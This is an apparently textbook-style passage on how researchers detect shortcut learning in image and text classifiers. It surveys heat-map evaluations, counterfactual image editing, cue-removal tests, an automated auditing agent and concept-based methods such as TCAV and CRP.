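The same thing happens with text, where heat maps score words instead of pixels. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Filippova and Ebert (2022) describe an experiment they ran with Jasmijn Bastings and others on a film review classifier. The team inserted two made-up words, "zeroa" and "onea", into some of the training reviews. When both words appeared, their order determined the label, but neither word alone affected it.

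The classifier got every modified test review right, while one trained on the original reviews did no better than chance. The team then measured how often each method ranked the made-up words at the top. A method that used the size of the gradient had a precision of 1.00, compared with 0.78 for LIME, 0.71 for integrated gradients and 0.31 for the gradient multiplied by the input. LIME hides parts of the input and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. Shortcuts made of a single word were easy to find, but not every method reliably found the pair of words. The best method also varied with the model and the data.

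A precision of 1.00 means that the method found the right two words. A reader wouldn't necessarily see from the highlighting that their order was the shortcut, and might reasonably conclude that "zeroa" was a negative word and "onea" a positive one. The test reviews do show that the order was the shortcut, because a rule that ignored it couldn't have labelled them all correctly.

Zhou and colleagues ran a related test on beer reviews. They made the choice between "a" and "the" predict the label in one half of each review but not in the other. Some researchers read a network's attention weights as a measure of importance. When the informative words were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, while the uninformative ones received 12.6%. The network was over 97% accurate, so it had learned to use the informative half, but the attention weights didn't show this.

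### Heat that follows the picture

The false alarms on the MGH tag suggest that heat may fall on an object simply because it stands out. In 2026, Clark and colleagues tested this with 4,800 photos of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the collection. The shortcut version had a pale watermark on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos, the balanced version had it on half of each, and the third version had none.

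The networks trained on the shortcut version learned the shortcut. They had an AUC of 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test set.

The team then mapped the same test pictures with and without a watermark, using five attribution methods. They divided the average heat on the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was there and about 1 when it wasn't, however the network had been trained. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether it had been a shortcut or balanced during training explained only 2% to 3%.

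The methods behaved much like a simple edge detector, which doesn't involve the network. Some were also sensitive to how the computer stored the picture. The team reversed the coding so that bright pixels had low values, then retrained the networks, and the retrained networks did just as well. With two of the methods, the watermark now received less heat than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for two of the three training sets. This makes sense for a method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel's distance from a baseline of zero, because that distance is now small for a bright watermark.

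The heat may still have had something to do with the networks. A network trained on the balanced set may use the watermark as a suppressor, to work out what lies underneath. The watermark got the most heat in networks that had never seen one, but it also lowered their AUC, from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.85 on the shortcut test set. Some of the heat may therefore reflect a real response to something unfamiliar. The study measured how informative the watermark was during training, not how far it moved the score for each picture. It also used one small type of network and the methods' default settings.

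The result undermines the common inference that heat on a watermark means the classifier has learned a shortcut. It doesn't overturn the case of the horse and the copyright tag, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also pasted the tag onto a car. It also doesn't contradict Cardozo and colleagues, because the difference between shortcut and balanced training was tiny but statistically clear, and a classifier trained on many networks might detect a difference far too small for a person to see on one map.

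### Comparing the maps of three networks

A more recent method, OSCAR, compares maps from several networks instead of interpreting one map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test whether a model relies on features linked to a sensitive attribute such as sex. OSCAR needs the model under audit, a baseline trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and a third model trained to predict sex.

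OSCAR makes a heat map of every test image for each model, divides the maps into regions and ranks the regions by their average heat. It then takes the median rank of each region over all the images, which gives one ranking per model. Next, it uses the baseline's ranking to predict the other two, and keeps the parts it can't predict, $e_{\text{audited}}$ and $e_{\text{sex}}$. The result is the correlation between these leftovers:

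$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}(e_{\text{audited}},\, e_{\text{sex}})$$

For a model that detects blond hair in photographs of celebrities, the baseline should rank the hair highly. If both the audited model and the model that predicts sex rank the chin higher than expected from the baseline, the chin raises the correlation.

The researchers planted shortcuts by selecting which unaltered images to train on. Of 10,000 celebrity photographs, only 25 showed women who weren't blond and 25 showed blond men. One network trained on them correctly classified only 21% of the group it did worst on. The team also trained models to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, with similar imbalances between the sexes in the training data.

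For convolutional networks, the correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 on faces and from 0.76 to 0.92 on chest X-rays, and reached 0.89 on brain scans. As the team added more of the rare combinations to the training data, the correlation became negative for faces and fell towards zero for chest X-rays.

A common alternative is to test whether a simple classifier can predict the person's sex from the network's internal features. For one type of network trained on faces, that classifier had an AUC of 0.98 after the most skewed training and 0.97 after balanced training, so it barely distinguished a model with the shortcut from one without it, whereas OSCAR did distinguish them. OSCAR may also be less vulnerable to the problem that Clark and colleagues found, because all three models are tested on the same images. Heat that comes only from bright or sharp edges should therefore appear in all three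 rankings, and the comparison with the baseline should remove much of it.

But OSCAR compares rankings of image regions. On faces, it highlighted the lower part of the face, which contains facial hair, make-up and the shape of the jaw. The audited model could use lipstick while the model that predicts sex uses beards, and both would rank the mouth and chin highly. On chest X-rays, the highlighted regions were widely scattered. Achara and colleagues suggest that shadows from breast tissue may partly explain this, but warn that the models' behavior may not match this human explanation.

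OSCAR therefore finds places linked to an attribute. Many visible features help predict sex, and the method doesn't identify which of them the audited model uses. The auditor also has to choose the attribute in advance, have labels for it, and align the images so that each region corresponds across them.

An intervention strengthens the face result. The team reduced the influence of the suspect regions inside the network and increased the influence of the regions linked to the task. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 21% to 75% for one type of network and from 17% to 38% for another. Shuffled versions of the maps averaged only 21% and 27%. On chest X-rays, the same intervention raised accuracy from 26% to 30% for one type and lowered it from 35% to 33% for the other. Reducing a region's influence affects every feature in it, so the improvement on faces supports the choice of regions but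 doesn't show whether the network relied on a beard, lipstick or the jaw.

### Full marks for the right place

Most of these experiments planted a compact, simple shortcut and tied it closely to the label. The shortcuts found in the field are often messier. The aeroplane classifier relied only in part on the borders of the picture, and the COVID-19 networks could have used side markers, borders or body position. If a method fails on a plain tag, we have little reason to trust it with these messier shortcuts, but success on a tag doesn't show that it would find them. Zhou's networks are also unusual because they were trained on random labels, so learning about birds would not have helped them predict the labels.

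The scoring is a bigger problem for identifying the feature the network uses. Adebayo's ideal map, Zhou's share of heat and Kim's overlap all give high scores to heat in the right place, whichever feature the network uses there.

To test whether an explanation method can identify the feature a network uses, researchers could plant two features in the same place. For example, they could train one network on films where only the wording of the WARD 3 label predicts the diagnosis and the label's brightness varies at random, and another on films where only the brightness predicts it. They could then change one property at a time to check which one each network relies on, and see whether the explanation method shows which network uses the wording and which uses the brightness.

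The closest example is a second experiment by Clark and colleagues, on photographs of animals and vehicles. For the shortcut version of the data, they darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. The networks learned to rely on lightness, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer matched the class. Because the change covered the whole picture, its location couldn't help an auditor identify the shortcut.

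The networks received each pixel as separate values for hue, lightness and saturation, so the heat could be divided among these three features. If the heat reflected what a network relied on, lightness should have received a larger share in the shortcut networks. With four of the five methods, its share instead rose for bright pictures and fell for dark ones, whatever the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, an older method related to guided backpropagation, gave lightness a slightly larger share on both darkened and lightened pictures, but only for the networks that had learned the shortcut.

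## Changing the image to find out which feature matters

Clark and colleagues tested their networks on pictures in which lightness no longer matched the class, and confirmed that the networks relied on lightness. An auditor can run a similar test on somebody else's model. The auditor can identify the feature by changing what appears at one location, and can find out whether position matters too by moving the same content elsewhere.

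### Two tokens in two corners

In an invented example, hospitals A and B mark their chest films with different metal tokens. An auditor paints out the original token on a set of films and makes four copies of each film, one for each combination of token (A's or B's) and corner (top left or top right). The table gives the network's average log-odds of disease, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of disease to the probability of no disease. A value of 0 means even chances.

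| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A's token** | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| **B's token** | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The content effect is the average difference between the rows, and the position effect is the average difference between the columns:

$$\text{content} = \frac{(2.0-0.1)+(1.9-0.0)}{2} = 1.9 \qquad \text{position} = \frac{(2.0-1.9)+(0.1-0.0)}{2} = 0.1$$

Replacing B's token with A's multiplies the odds of disease by $e^{1.9}$, or about 6.7. Moving a token from right to left multiplies them by only about 1.1. The network therefore relies on something about the tokens' content, and very little on which corner they are in.

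The averages are a fair summary here because the content effect is 1.9 on both sides. If A's token had scored 2.0 on the left but 0.0 on the right, the content effect would be 1.9 on the left and 0 on the right, and the average of 0.95 would describe neither side. Such a network would rely on a combination of content and position, as the COVID-19 network did when it responded to shoulders at the top of the frame. An auditor who tested only one corner would miss that the content effect depends on position.

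The tokens still differ in several ways, since A's might be brighter as well as having a different letter. So the auditor makes a blank token with the same size, shape and average brightness as A's. If the blank scores 0.2 in the left corner, A's lettering accounts for $2.0-0.2=1.8$ of the difference between the tokens. If it scores 1.9 instead, the lettering hardly matters, and the classifier is probably using the brightness, size or shape that the blank shares with A's token. To separate the letter from its typeface, the auditor could next print A's letter in B's typeface.

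DeGrave and colleagues ran a real experiment of this kind in their COVID-19 study, but they swapped whole markers, which changed the style, letter and brightness together.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten properties with two values each require 1,024 versions of every film, so an auditor usually has to guess which few are worth testing.

### A cat with elephant skin

Researchers have used the same logic to study shape and texture, which occupy the same part of a picture. The cat with an elephant's skin comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The team took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. A style-transfer program repainted the objects with textures from other categories, producing 1,280 *cue-conflict* images. The team used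 only source pictures that all four of its networks had recognised, so a network that called the repainted cat an elephant could still recognise the original cat.

People chose the shape's category in 95.9% of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, and a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

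The team then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% after training on the ordinary photographs. The test therefore responds to changes in what a network has learned, and the network's design doesn't force it to prefer texture.

Burgert and colleagues object that the images changed more than texture, because the texture pictures also carried colour and pieces of outline. Geirhos and colleagues' description supports this, since many of their textures for man-made objects were pictures of the same object repeated many times. A network that labels a car covered in little bottles as "bottle" may well be recognising the bottles' shape.

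The style transfer also spread the texture beyond the object to the background, so the texture occupied more of the picture than the shape did. This breaks the rule of keeping the location fixed. In the human tests, people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Even a perfect conflict image measures which cue has the stronger effect, which isn't quite the same as measuring which cues the network relies on. Suppose that shape adds 2 to a network's score for a class and texture adds 3. The network would choose the class that matches the texture in every conflict. Yet removing the shape from an ordinary cat image would lower the cat score from 5 to 3, so the network relies on both cues.

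### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided this problem by removing cues. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into square tiles and shuffled them, with a 3 by 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but largely preserves edges. To remove colour, they turned the picture grey. Twenty people and a range of networks then classified the results. The table shows how much of their original accuracy they kept:

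| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, a transformer version | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more from the finer shuffle than from the texture filter, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it recognises objects mainly by texture. Modern training methods nearly halved the loss from the finer shuffle without changing the network's design.

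But the edits didn't remove equal amounts of each cue. In the team's own checks, with nearly the same settings, the texture filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy with half the texture remaining might do much worse with none. Shuffling also creates straight seams that ordinary photographs don't contain, and these may cause some of the lost accuracy. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also note that some modern training methods resemble the edits, which could make networks trained that way look less reliant on shape than they are.

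Part of the dispute is about definitions. A tile in the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, and the pattern inside it could count as a texture or as a small shape. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, but they say a texture can contain shapes at a very local level. Both experiments are consistent with an ordinary ResNet-50 that uses small, detailed patterns and relies less than people do on how they fit together. However, calling these patterns "texture" leads to different predictions about a new picture than calling them "local shape", so an auditor should say which edit produced the result.

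Removing one cue at a time can also miss a feature that has a substitute. If a network can recognise a horse from either its outline or its coat, removing just one may not lower its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed cues in pairs, leaving only shape, texture or colour. On everyday photographs, networks did best with only shape, worse with only texture, and lost nearly all their accuracy with only colour.

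Wang and colleagues go further in this direction by searching for frequency shortcuts to find out how little of a picture is enough. Each of the search's six rounds keeps 60% of the frequencies it draws from, which leaves $0.6^6$, or about 5%. An earlier method removed one frequency at a time, so it could overlook frequencies that matter only together. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would also have taken 8,500 hours for ImageNet, compared with 220 for theirs.

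### Letting a generator choose the edit

For most of these tests, somebody has to think of the feature first. A generator can help find one by producing a *counterfactual image*, an edited picture that differs from the original in some feature and changes the model's output. *Explaining in Style* (2021), by researchers at Google, presents StylEx, a method designed to change one feature at a time.

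StylEx starts with a finished classifier $C$, which stays fixed. An encoder turns each picture $x$ into a list of numbers. A generator receives this list and the classifier's output for the picture, and draws a copy, $x'$. A third network, the discriminator, tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. The encoder and generator learn by reducing the sum of four penalties:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{cls}}$$

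The penalty $L_{\text{adv}}$ is high when the discriminator correctly identifies the copy as generated, and $L_{\text{rec}}$ is high when the copy doesn't resemble the original. $L_{\text{reg}}$ is a standard term that regularizes the generator. The unusual term, $L_{\text{cls}}$, measures how far the classifier's output for the copy differs from its output for the original. It penalizes leaving out details that the classifier uses, even if they are too small to affect the overall resemblance.

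The generator contains thousands of internal settings, called style coordinates, which work like dials. One might control the size of the pupils and another the shape of the ears. To explain the label "dog", a search procedure takes pictures that the classifier doesn't label as dogs, turns every dial up and down, and records how much the dog score changes. It ignores dials that raise the average score whether turned up or down. It selects the dial with the largest average effect, sets aside the pictures on which that dial had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.

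For a cat-and-dog classifier, the top dials controlled whether the mouth was open, the shape of the eyes, and whether the ears were pointed or dropped. A heat map could highlight the eyes, but it couldn't show that larger pupils would lower the classifier's score for "cat".

The researchers tested how often changing up to ten dials reversed the classifier's answer, using 1,000 random pictures for each task. They repeated the test with a generator trained without the classifier:

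| Task | StylEx | Generator trained without the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic swelling of the retina | 100% | 0% |
| Perceived age of a face | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Perceived gender of a face | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Cat or dog | 25.0% | 15.7% |

Without information from the classifier, the generator drew only retinas that the classifier called healthy. An auditor using it would have found no feature that mattered, although the classifier was at least 95% accurate and must have been relying on something in the images. For cats and dogs, ten changes usually weren't enough to reverse the classifier's answer because the animals differ in so many ways, but forty changes reversed 94% of the answers.

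A dial has no label, so a person still has to name what it does. In one user study, people watched animations of a dial turning and had to recognise the same dial on another picture. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the task. In another study, participants described the most prominent change in one to four words, and all of them used the word "glasses" for the top dial of the perceived-age classifier.

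Even if people agree on a word for what the dial changes, the word may not name the feature that changed the score. The dial might also have deepened the wrinkles around the eyes, and the classifier may have responded to those rather than to the more noticeable glasses. Pasting the same pair of glasses onto unedited photographs would test whether glasses alone change the score.

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye, and to chest X-rays. Their models predicted demographic information and conditions affecting the rest of the body, tasks for which experts often don't know what to look for. The researchers trained a classifier, trained StylEx on it, picked the dials with the most effect, and gave the resulting pictures to a panel of experts from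 several disciplines. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a Google article of the same name, say the panel's task was to identify and interpret the visual cues.

This process produces a list of hypotheses. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review, notes that the method isn't designed to establish causes and that social and cultural factors can complicate its results. Editing an image does show what causes the *classifier's* score to change, provided that one can say what the edit altered, but it doesn't show that the feature is related to the disease. For example, if adding eye make-up to a photograph changed a model's prediction of a blood disorder, the explanation might be a difference in who wears make-up.

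### Dermatologists name the changes

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, is the most thorough audit of this kind. It examined five classifiers that tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. A heat map is particularly unhelpful for this task because colour, pattern and border all lie in or around the same mole. Two of the classifiers came from academic research (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), two came from smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), and the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, imitated the winner of a 2020 competition. A journal published the work as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

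The team used 20,260 pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. It trained a separate generator for each classifier and each collection to make two versions of a picture, one the classifier would call benign and one it would call malignant. Comparing these two versions is safer than comparing one with the original, because any blurring or change of tint the generator adds to everything will appear in both. The team also altered an existing method so that the generator would learn to change only what affected the classifier's output.

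Dermatologists first discarded pairs with visible flaws, and the team removed those that failed to produce the intended answers. Two dermatologists then worked separately through thousands of the remaining images in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version it considered malignant. They recorded every difference they noticed in their own words. These are some of the features they found:

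| Change in the picture | Typical effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Darker mole | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope pictures |
| More colours in the mole | Usually more malignant |
| Pinker surrounding skin | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma |
| More hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign in dermatoscope pictures, sometimes more malignant in ordinary photographs |
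| More pronounced skin grooves | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| Darker surrounding skin in ordinary photographs | More malignant |

Dermatologists also treat a darker mole and more colours as warning signs. Hair and skin grooves are more doubtful signs, though they may indicate the mole's location on the body or the patient's age. ModelDerm's opposite response to dark moles occurred on dermatoscope pictures, which it was not trained on.

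The team checked one of these findings without the generator. If the surrounding skin looked pinker because of lighting or camera settings, tinting the entire picture should have the same effect. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope pictures and ran every classifier again. Making the pictures pinker again moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output.

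This is strong evidence for the feature, because the edit was simple, the researchers knew exactly what it changed, and they applied it to real pictures. It also helped to settle what to call the feature. "Pinker skin" could have meant inflammation, but tinting the whole picture was enough to produce the effect. Few of the other findings can be checked this way, because no existing tool could reliably add, for instance, an irregular pattern of pigment without changing anything else.

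How often the dermatologists notice a change is a poor guide to how much it affects the score. Differences in pinkness appeared most often in SIIM-ISIC's pairs, at 42%, but DeepDerm reacted most strongly to the tint. A feature that is hard to see may appear in few of the notes and still affect the score greatly.

The darker skin in the malignant versions could come from darker skin tone, dimmer light or a different camera setting. The generator had learned from pictures in which these look alike, and the dermatologists couldn't tell them apart. A classifier that responds to skin tone may raise more false alarms for patients with dark skin, and one that responds to lighting may do so indirectly, because many cameras are designed to reproduce light skin well. Photographs of the same patients under several lamps would help distinguish these explanations.

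The dermatologists used their own words instead of a fixed list of suspected features, but they could report only what they noticed and could describe. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss patterns specific to the classifiers. The pairs also provide little evidence about features that are rare in the collections, such as a sticking plaster beside the mole.

### Steering a diffusion model

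Many newer counterfactual methods use diffusion models. Such a model learns to remove random noise from pictures, and can then produce a new picture by starting with noise and cleaning it up in many small steps. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, a September 2026 review, describes how the classifier under audit can guide this process. At each step, the program moves the picture in a direction that makes it both more realistic and more likely to receive the desired label $y$:

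$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term on the right comes from the diffusion model and favours realistic pictures, while the second comes from the classifier and favours the label. Using the second term alone tends to produce an *adversarial example*, a picture with faint noise that means nothing to a person but changes the classifier's answer. To edit an existing picture instead of creating a new one, the program adds only some noise to it, which preserves much of the original.

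In 2025, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reported that eye specialists could hardly distinguish diffusion counterfactuals of the retina from real images. A classifier is therefore less likely to be reacting to an obvious flaw in the picture.

Realism can make it harder to isolate a feature. A diffusion model learns which features occur together in its training pictures. If most films of collapsed lungs in an archive also show a chest drain, the most realistic way to add a collapse may be to add a drain with it. The classifier's output will change, but the auditor won't know whether the collapse or the drain changed it. A film with a collapse and no drain would be more useful, even if it were less typical.

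One way around this is to tell the generator what to change. *Neuro-Geometric Graph Transformers with Differentiable Radiographic Geometry for Spinal X-Ray Image Analysis*, published in January 2026, describes a diffusion model that alters the geometry of the vertebrae and discs by a chosen amount while preserving the texture of the film. The classifier's probability of disease rose steadily as the geometry became more abnormal. A steady rise is better evidence than a single changed prediction, because an accidental flaw in the generated image is less likely to grow along with the chosen feature. However, the auditor has to choose the feature in advance, so this method can only test features the auditor already suspects.

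Developers can also add counterfactual images to the training data to repair a model, as Delzer and Bender describe.

### An agent that revises its guesses

A language model can do some of the guessing about which features matter. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that receives a vision model and an object, such as a teddy bear, and tries to find out which other features raise or lower the model's score for that object. The agent can look up the highest-scoring real pictures, generate pictures from a description, edit existing ones, and write short programs that combine these steps.

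When the agent reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes descriptions of 10 pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and 10 that should score low. All 20 contain the object. An image generator draws them and the vision model scores them. If the two groups' scores aren't far enough apart, the agent studies the exceptions and starts again. In one run, it first concluded that a detector gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. But the highest-scoring pictures showed children playing with the bear, so the agent changed its hypothesis. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, and a full ten rounds cost about $3.

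To test the agent, the team built 130 detectors with known preferences of 18 types. Each combined an object detector with a second model that checked for a condition and lowered the score when it wasn't met. For example, one detector preferred red buses, and others preferred green, blue, black or white ones. This comes close to the missing test, where two features are in the same place. A heat map could be centred on the bus for all five detectors, but a correct description has to name the colour.

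The agent's descriptions predicted the detectors' scores better than descriptions from three simpler methods, one of which used the same tools without the self-check. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4 judged which description was closer to the truth. When its preference was strong, GPT-4 chose the agent's description over another method's 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

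These two measures can give different results because a description may predict scores without naming the right feature. One detector responded to benches that were either wooden or on a beach. The agent concluded that the detector responded more strongly to "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Traditional park benches are often wooden, so pictures made from this description might well score high. But a plain wooden bench in an office would score just as high, which would surprise someone who relied on the description.

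The agent found both features in four of five detectors that required two features together, but in only one of five that accepted either one. The version without the self-check never found both. The researchers suspect that the agent stopped looking once it found one feature that worked. Substitute features cause the same problem in tests that remove one cue at a time.

Bias in the image generator can also hide the feature a detector uses. The generator in these experiments almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". An agent examining a tie detector that prefers men would therefore see high scores for nearly every tie and little evidence that the wearer's gender matters. In an experiment that deliberately varied this bias, the agent always found the preference eventually, but it needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. The agent also did worse on detectors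 whose preferences run against stereotypes. Li and colleagues think the language model's own biases may limit the hypotheses it generates. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and agents built on current models may do considerably better.

The team also examined two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8, and repeated the comparisons with real photographs. The table gives average scores with and without the feature that the agent named:

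| Model and object | Feature | Generated pictures, with and without | Real photographs, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.21 and 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Pedestrian crossing | 0.54 and 0.33 | 0.49 and 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | Seen from behind or at an angle | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.18 and 0.03 |

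The differences are all in the same direction in real photographs, so they aren't just a product of the image generator. But their sizes changed a good deal. The gap for teachers shrank from 0.05 to 0.02, while the gap for cyclists grew from 0.03 to 0.15.

The real photographs were different pictures, so the crossing may not be the only difference between them. People on a crossing may be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars than people elsewhere in the street, and either difference could raise YOLOv8's score. Painting out the stripes under the same pedestrians would show how much of the gap in scores comes from the crossing itself.

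## Reading features from inside the network

An auditor who edits pictures has to infer which feature made the difference from how the classifier's output changes. With access to the network, the auditor can also examine its *activations*, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Researchers search these numbers for *concepts*, features that people can name or recognise from examples. A concept may correspond to a single channel or to a *direction*, a fixed mixture of several channels.

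### Starting from a named suspicion

TCAV, the concept test that Adebayo and colleagues tried on planted shortcuts, requires the most prior knowledge. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with a set of pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. They run both sets through the network as far as layer $l$ and train a simple linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, $v_C^l$, points towards "striped". For a picture $x$ with activations $f_l(x)$, they measure how fast the score for class $k$ changes as the activations move that way:

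$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l$$

Here $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, which turns the activations of layer $l$ into the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which $S$ is positive. If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. Even random pictures produce a direction, so the team repeats the procedure with different random sets, typically 500 times, and keeps a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

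The TCAV score measures how often a concept raises the class score, regardless of the size of the increase. A concept that raised the zebra score of every image by a trivial amount would get a perfect 1.0, so a high TCAV score doesn't show that the concept matters much.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each. They trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different share of wrong captions, then measured accuracy on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. For cabs, the accuracy results suggested that all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, the picture's TCAV score and the accuracy without captions both rose as the captions became less reliable.

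The caption was at the bottom of the photograph, so this experiment didn't require TCAV to separate two features in the same place. A variant called relative TCAV is better suited to that task. It trains the linear classifier on examples of one concept against examples of another, such as stripes against dots. For the X-ray label, an auditor could collect films that read WARD 3 in many typefaces and films with other words in the original typeface, then test which group's direction raises the disease score.

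Example pictures may share features other than the intended concept. When the researchers trained a direction on pictures labelled "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes. The direction had apparently picked up suits or ties. Sorting unrelated pictures this way is an easy way to check what a direction represents.

There is also a mathematical problem, which Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, discuss. The best direction for *detecting* a concept may differ from the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears. Take two channels that behave like the two pixels in the glare example:

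$$a_1 = z+\eta,\qquad a_2=\eta$$

Now $z$ is +1 for films with a chest drain and −1 for films without one, and $\eta$ is the film's brightness. The best linear detector subtracts the second channel from the first, so its direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Suppose the disease score is $a_2$, which does not depend on drains. The derivative along the detector's direction is $-1/\sqrt2$ (about −0.71) for every film. The TCAV score is therefore 0, it passes the significance test, and the auditor wrongly concludes that drains lower the disease score.

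Subtracting the average activations for films without a drain from the average for films with one gives the direction $(1,0)$ instead. The derivative along it is 0, which is correct. When Fel and colleagues trained a bird classifier to ignore the background, this *difference of means* worked better than the linear detectors they tried. But it requires the two sets of pictures to be otherwise alike. If films with drains were also brighter, the direction would partly reflect brightness.

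Even a well-chosen direction tests only the concept that the auditor supplied, and the planted blur showed that TCAV can miss even that.

### From one hot region to several channels

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) starts from a picture and doesn't need a named concept. Achtibat and colleagues built it on layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the copyright tag on the horse pictures. Let $R_j$ be the relevance of unit $j$, $z_j$ its total input, and $z_{ij}$ the part of that input that came from unit $i$ in the layer below. Unit $i$ then receives

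$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

CRP restricts this flow to chosen channels. At one layer, it keeps the relevance of units in those channels and sets the relevance of all other units to zero, then continues back to the pixels as usual.

Suppose a "text" channel has a relevance of 4 and a "metal" channel has a relevance of 1. If a pixel supplied three quarters of the text channel's input and half of the metal channel's, an ordinary map gives it $3+0.5=3.5$. CRP produces a separate map for each channel, giving the pixel 3 in the text map and 0.5 in the metal map. An auditor can also mark a hot region, add up each channel's relevance inside it, and rank the channels to get a list of candidate features for that region.

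The list contains only channel numbers, so somebody has to find out what each channel responds to. The usual way is to look at the pictures that activate it most strongly. CRP instead selects the pictures in which the channel has the most relevance for a prediction.

A channel can be active without supporting the answer. In one network, four channels responded to buttons and keys. For a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, a channel for laptop keys had negative relevance, and the fourth had almost none. For a picture of a laptop, the round-button channels counted against the answer and the laptop-key channel supported it.

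The best demonstration of CRP uses a photograph of a safe and VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. An ordinary heat map marked a horizontal band across the centre, where the photograph had a watermark. The team ranked the channels of a late layer by their relevance in that band. Judging by the pictures that activated them most strongly, the top channels seemed to respond to white strokes. The pictures in which those channels were most relevant were more specific, and showed white strokes in written characters.

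The researchers then switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another and recorded how the network's confidence changed. The watermark channels helped the network recognise the safe, but it could still do so from other evidence. Switching off a channel removes its signal across the whole picture, so if the safe had white numerals on its dial, the network would have lost those too. Painting out the watermark would measure the effect of the watermark alone.

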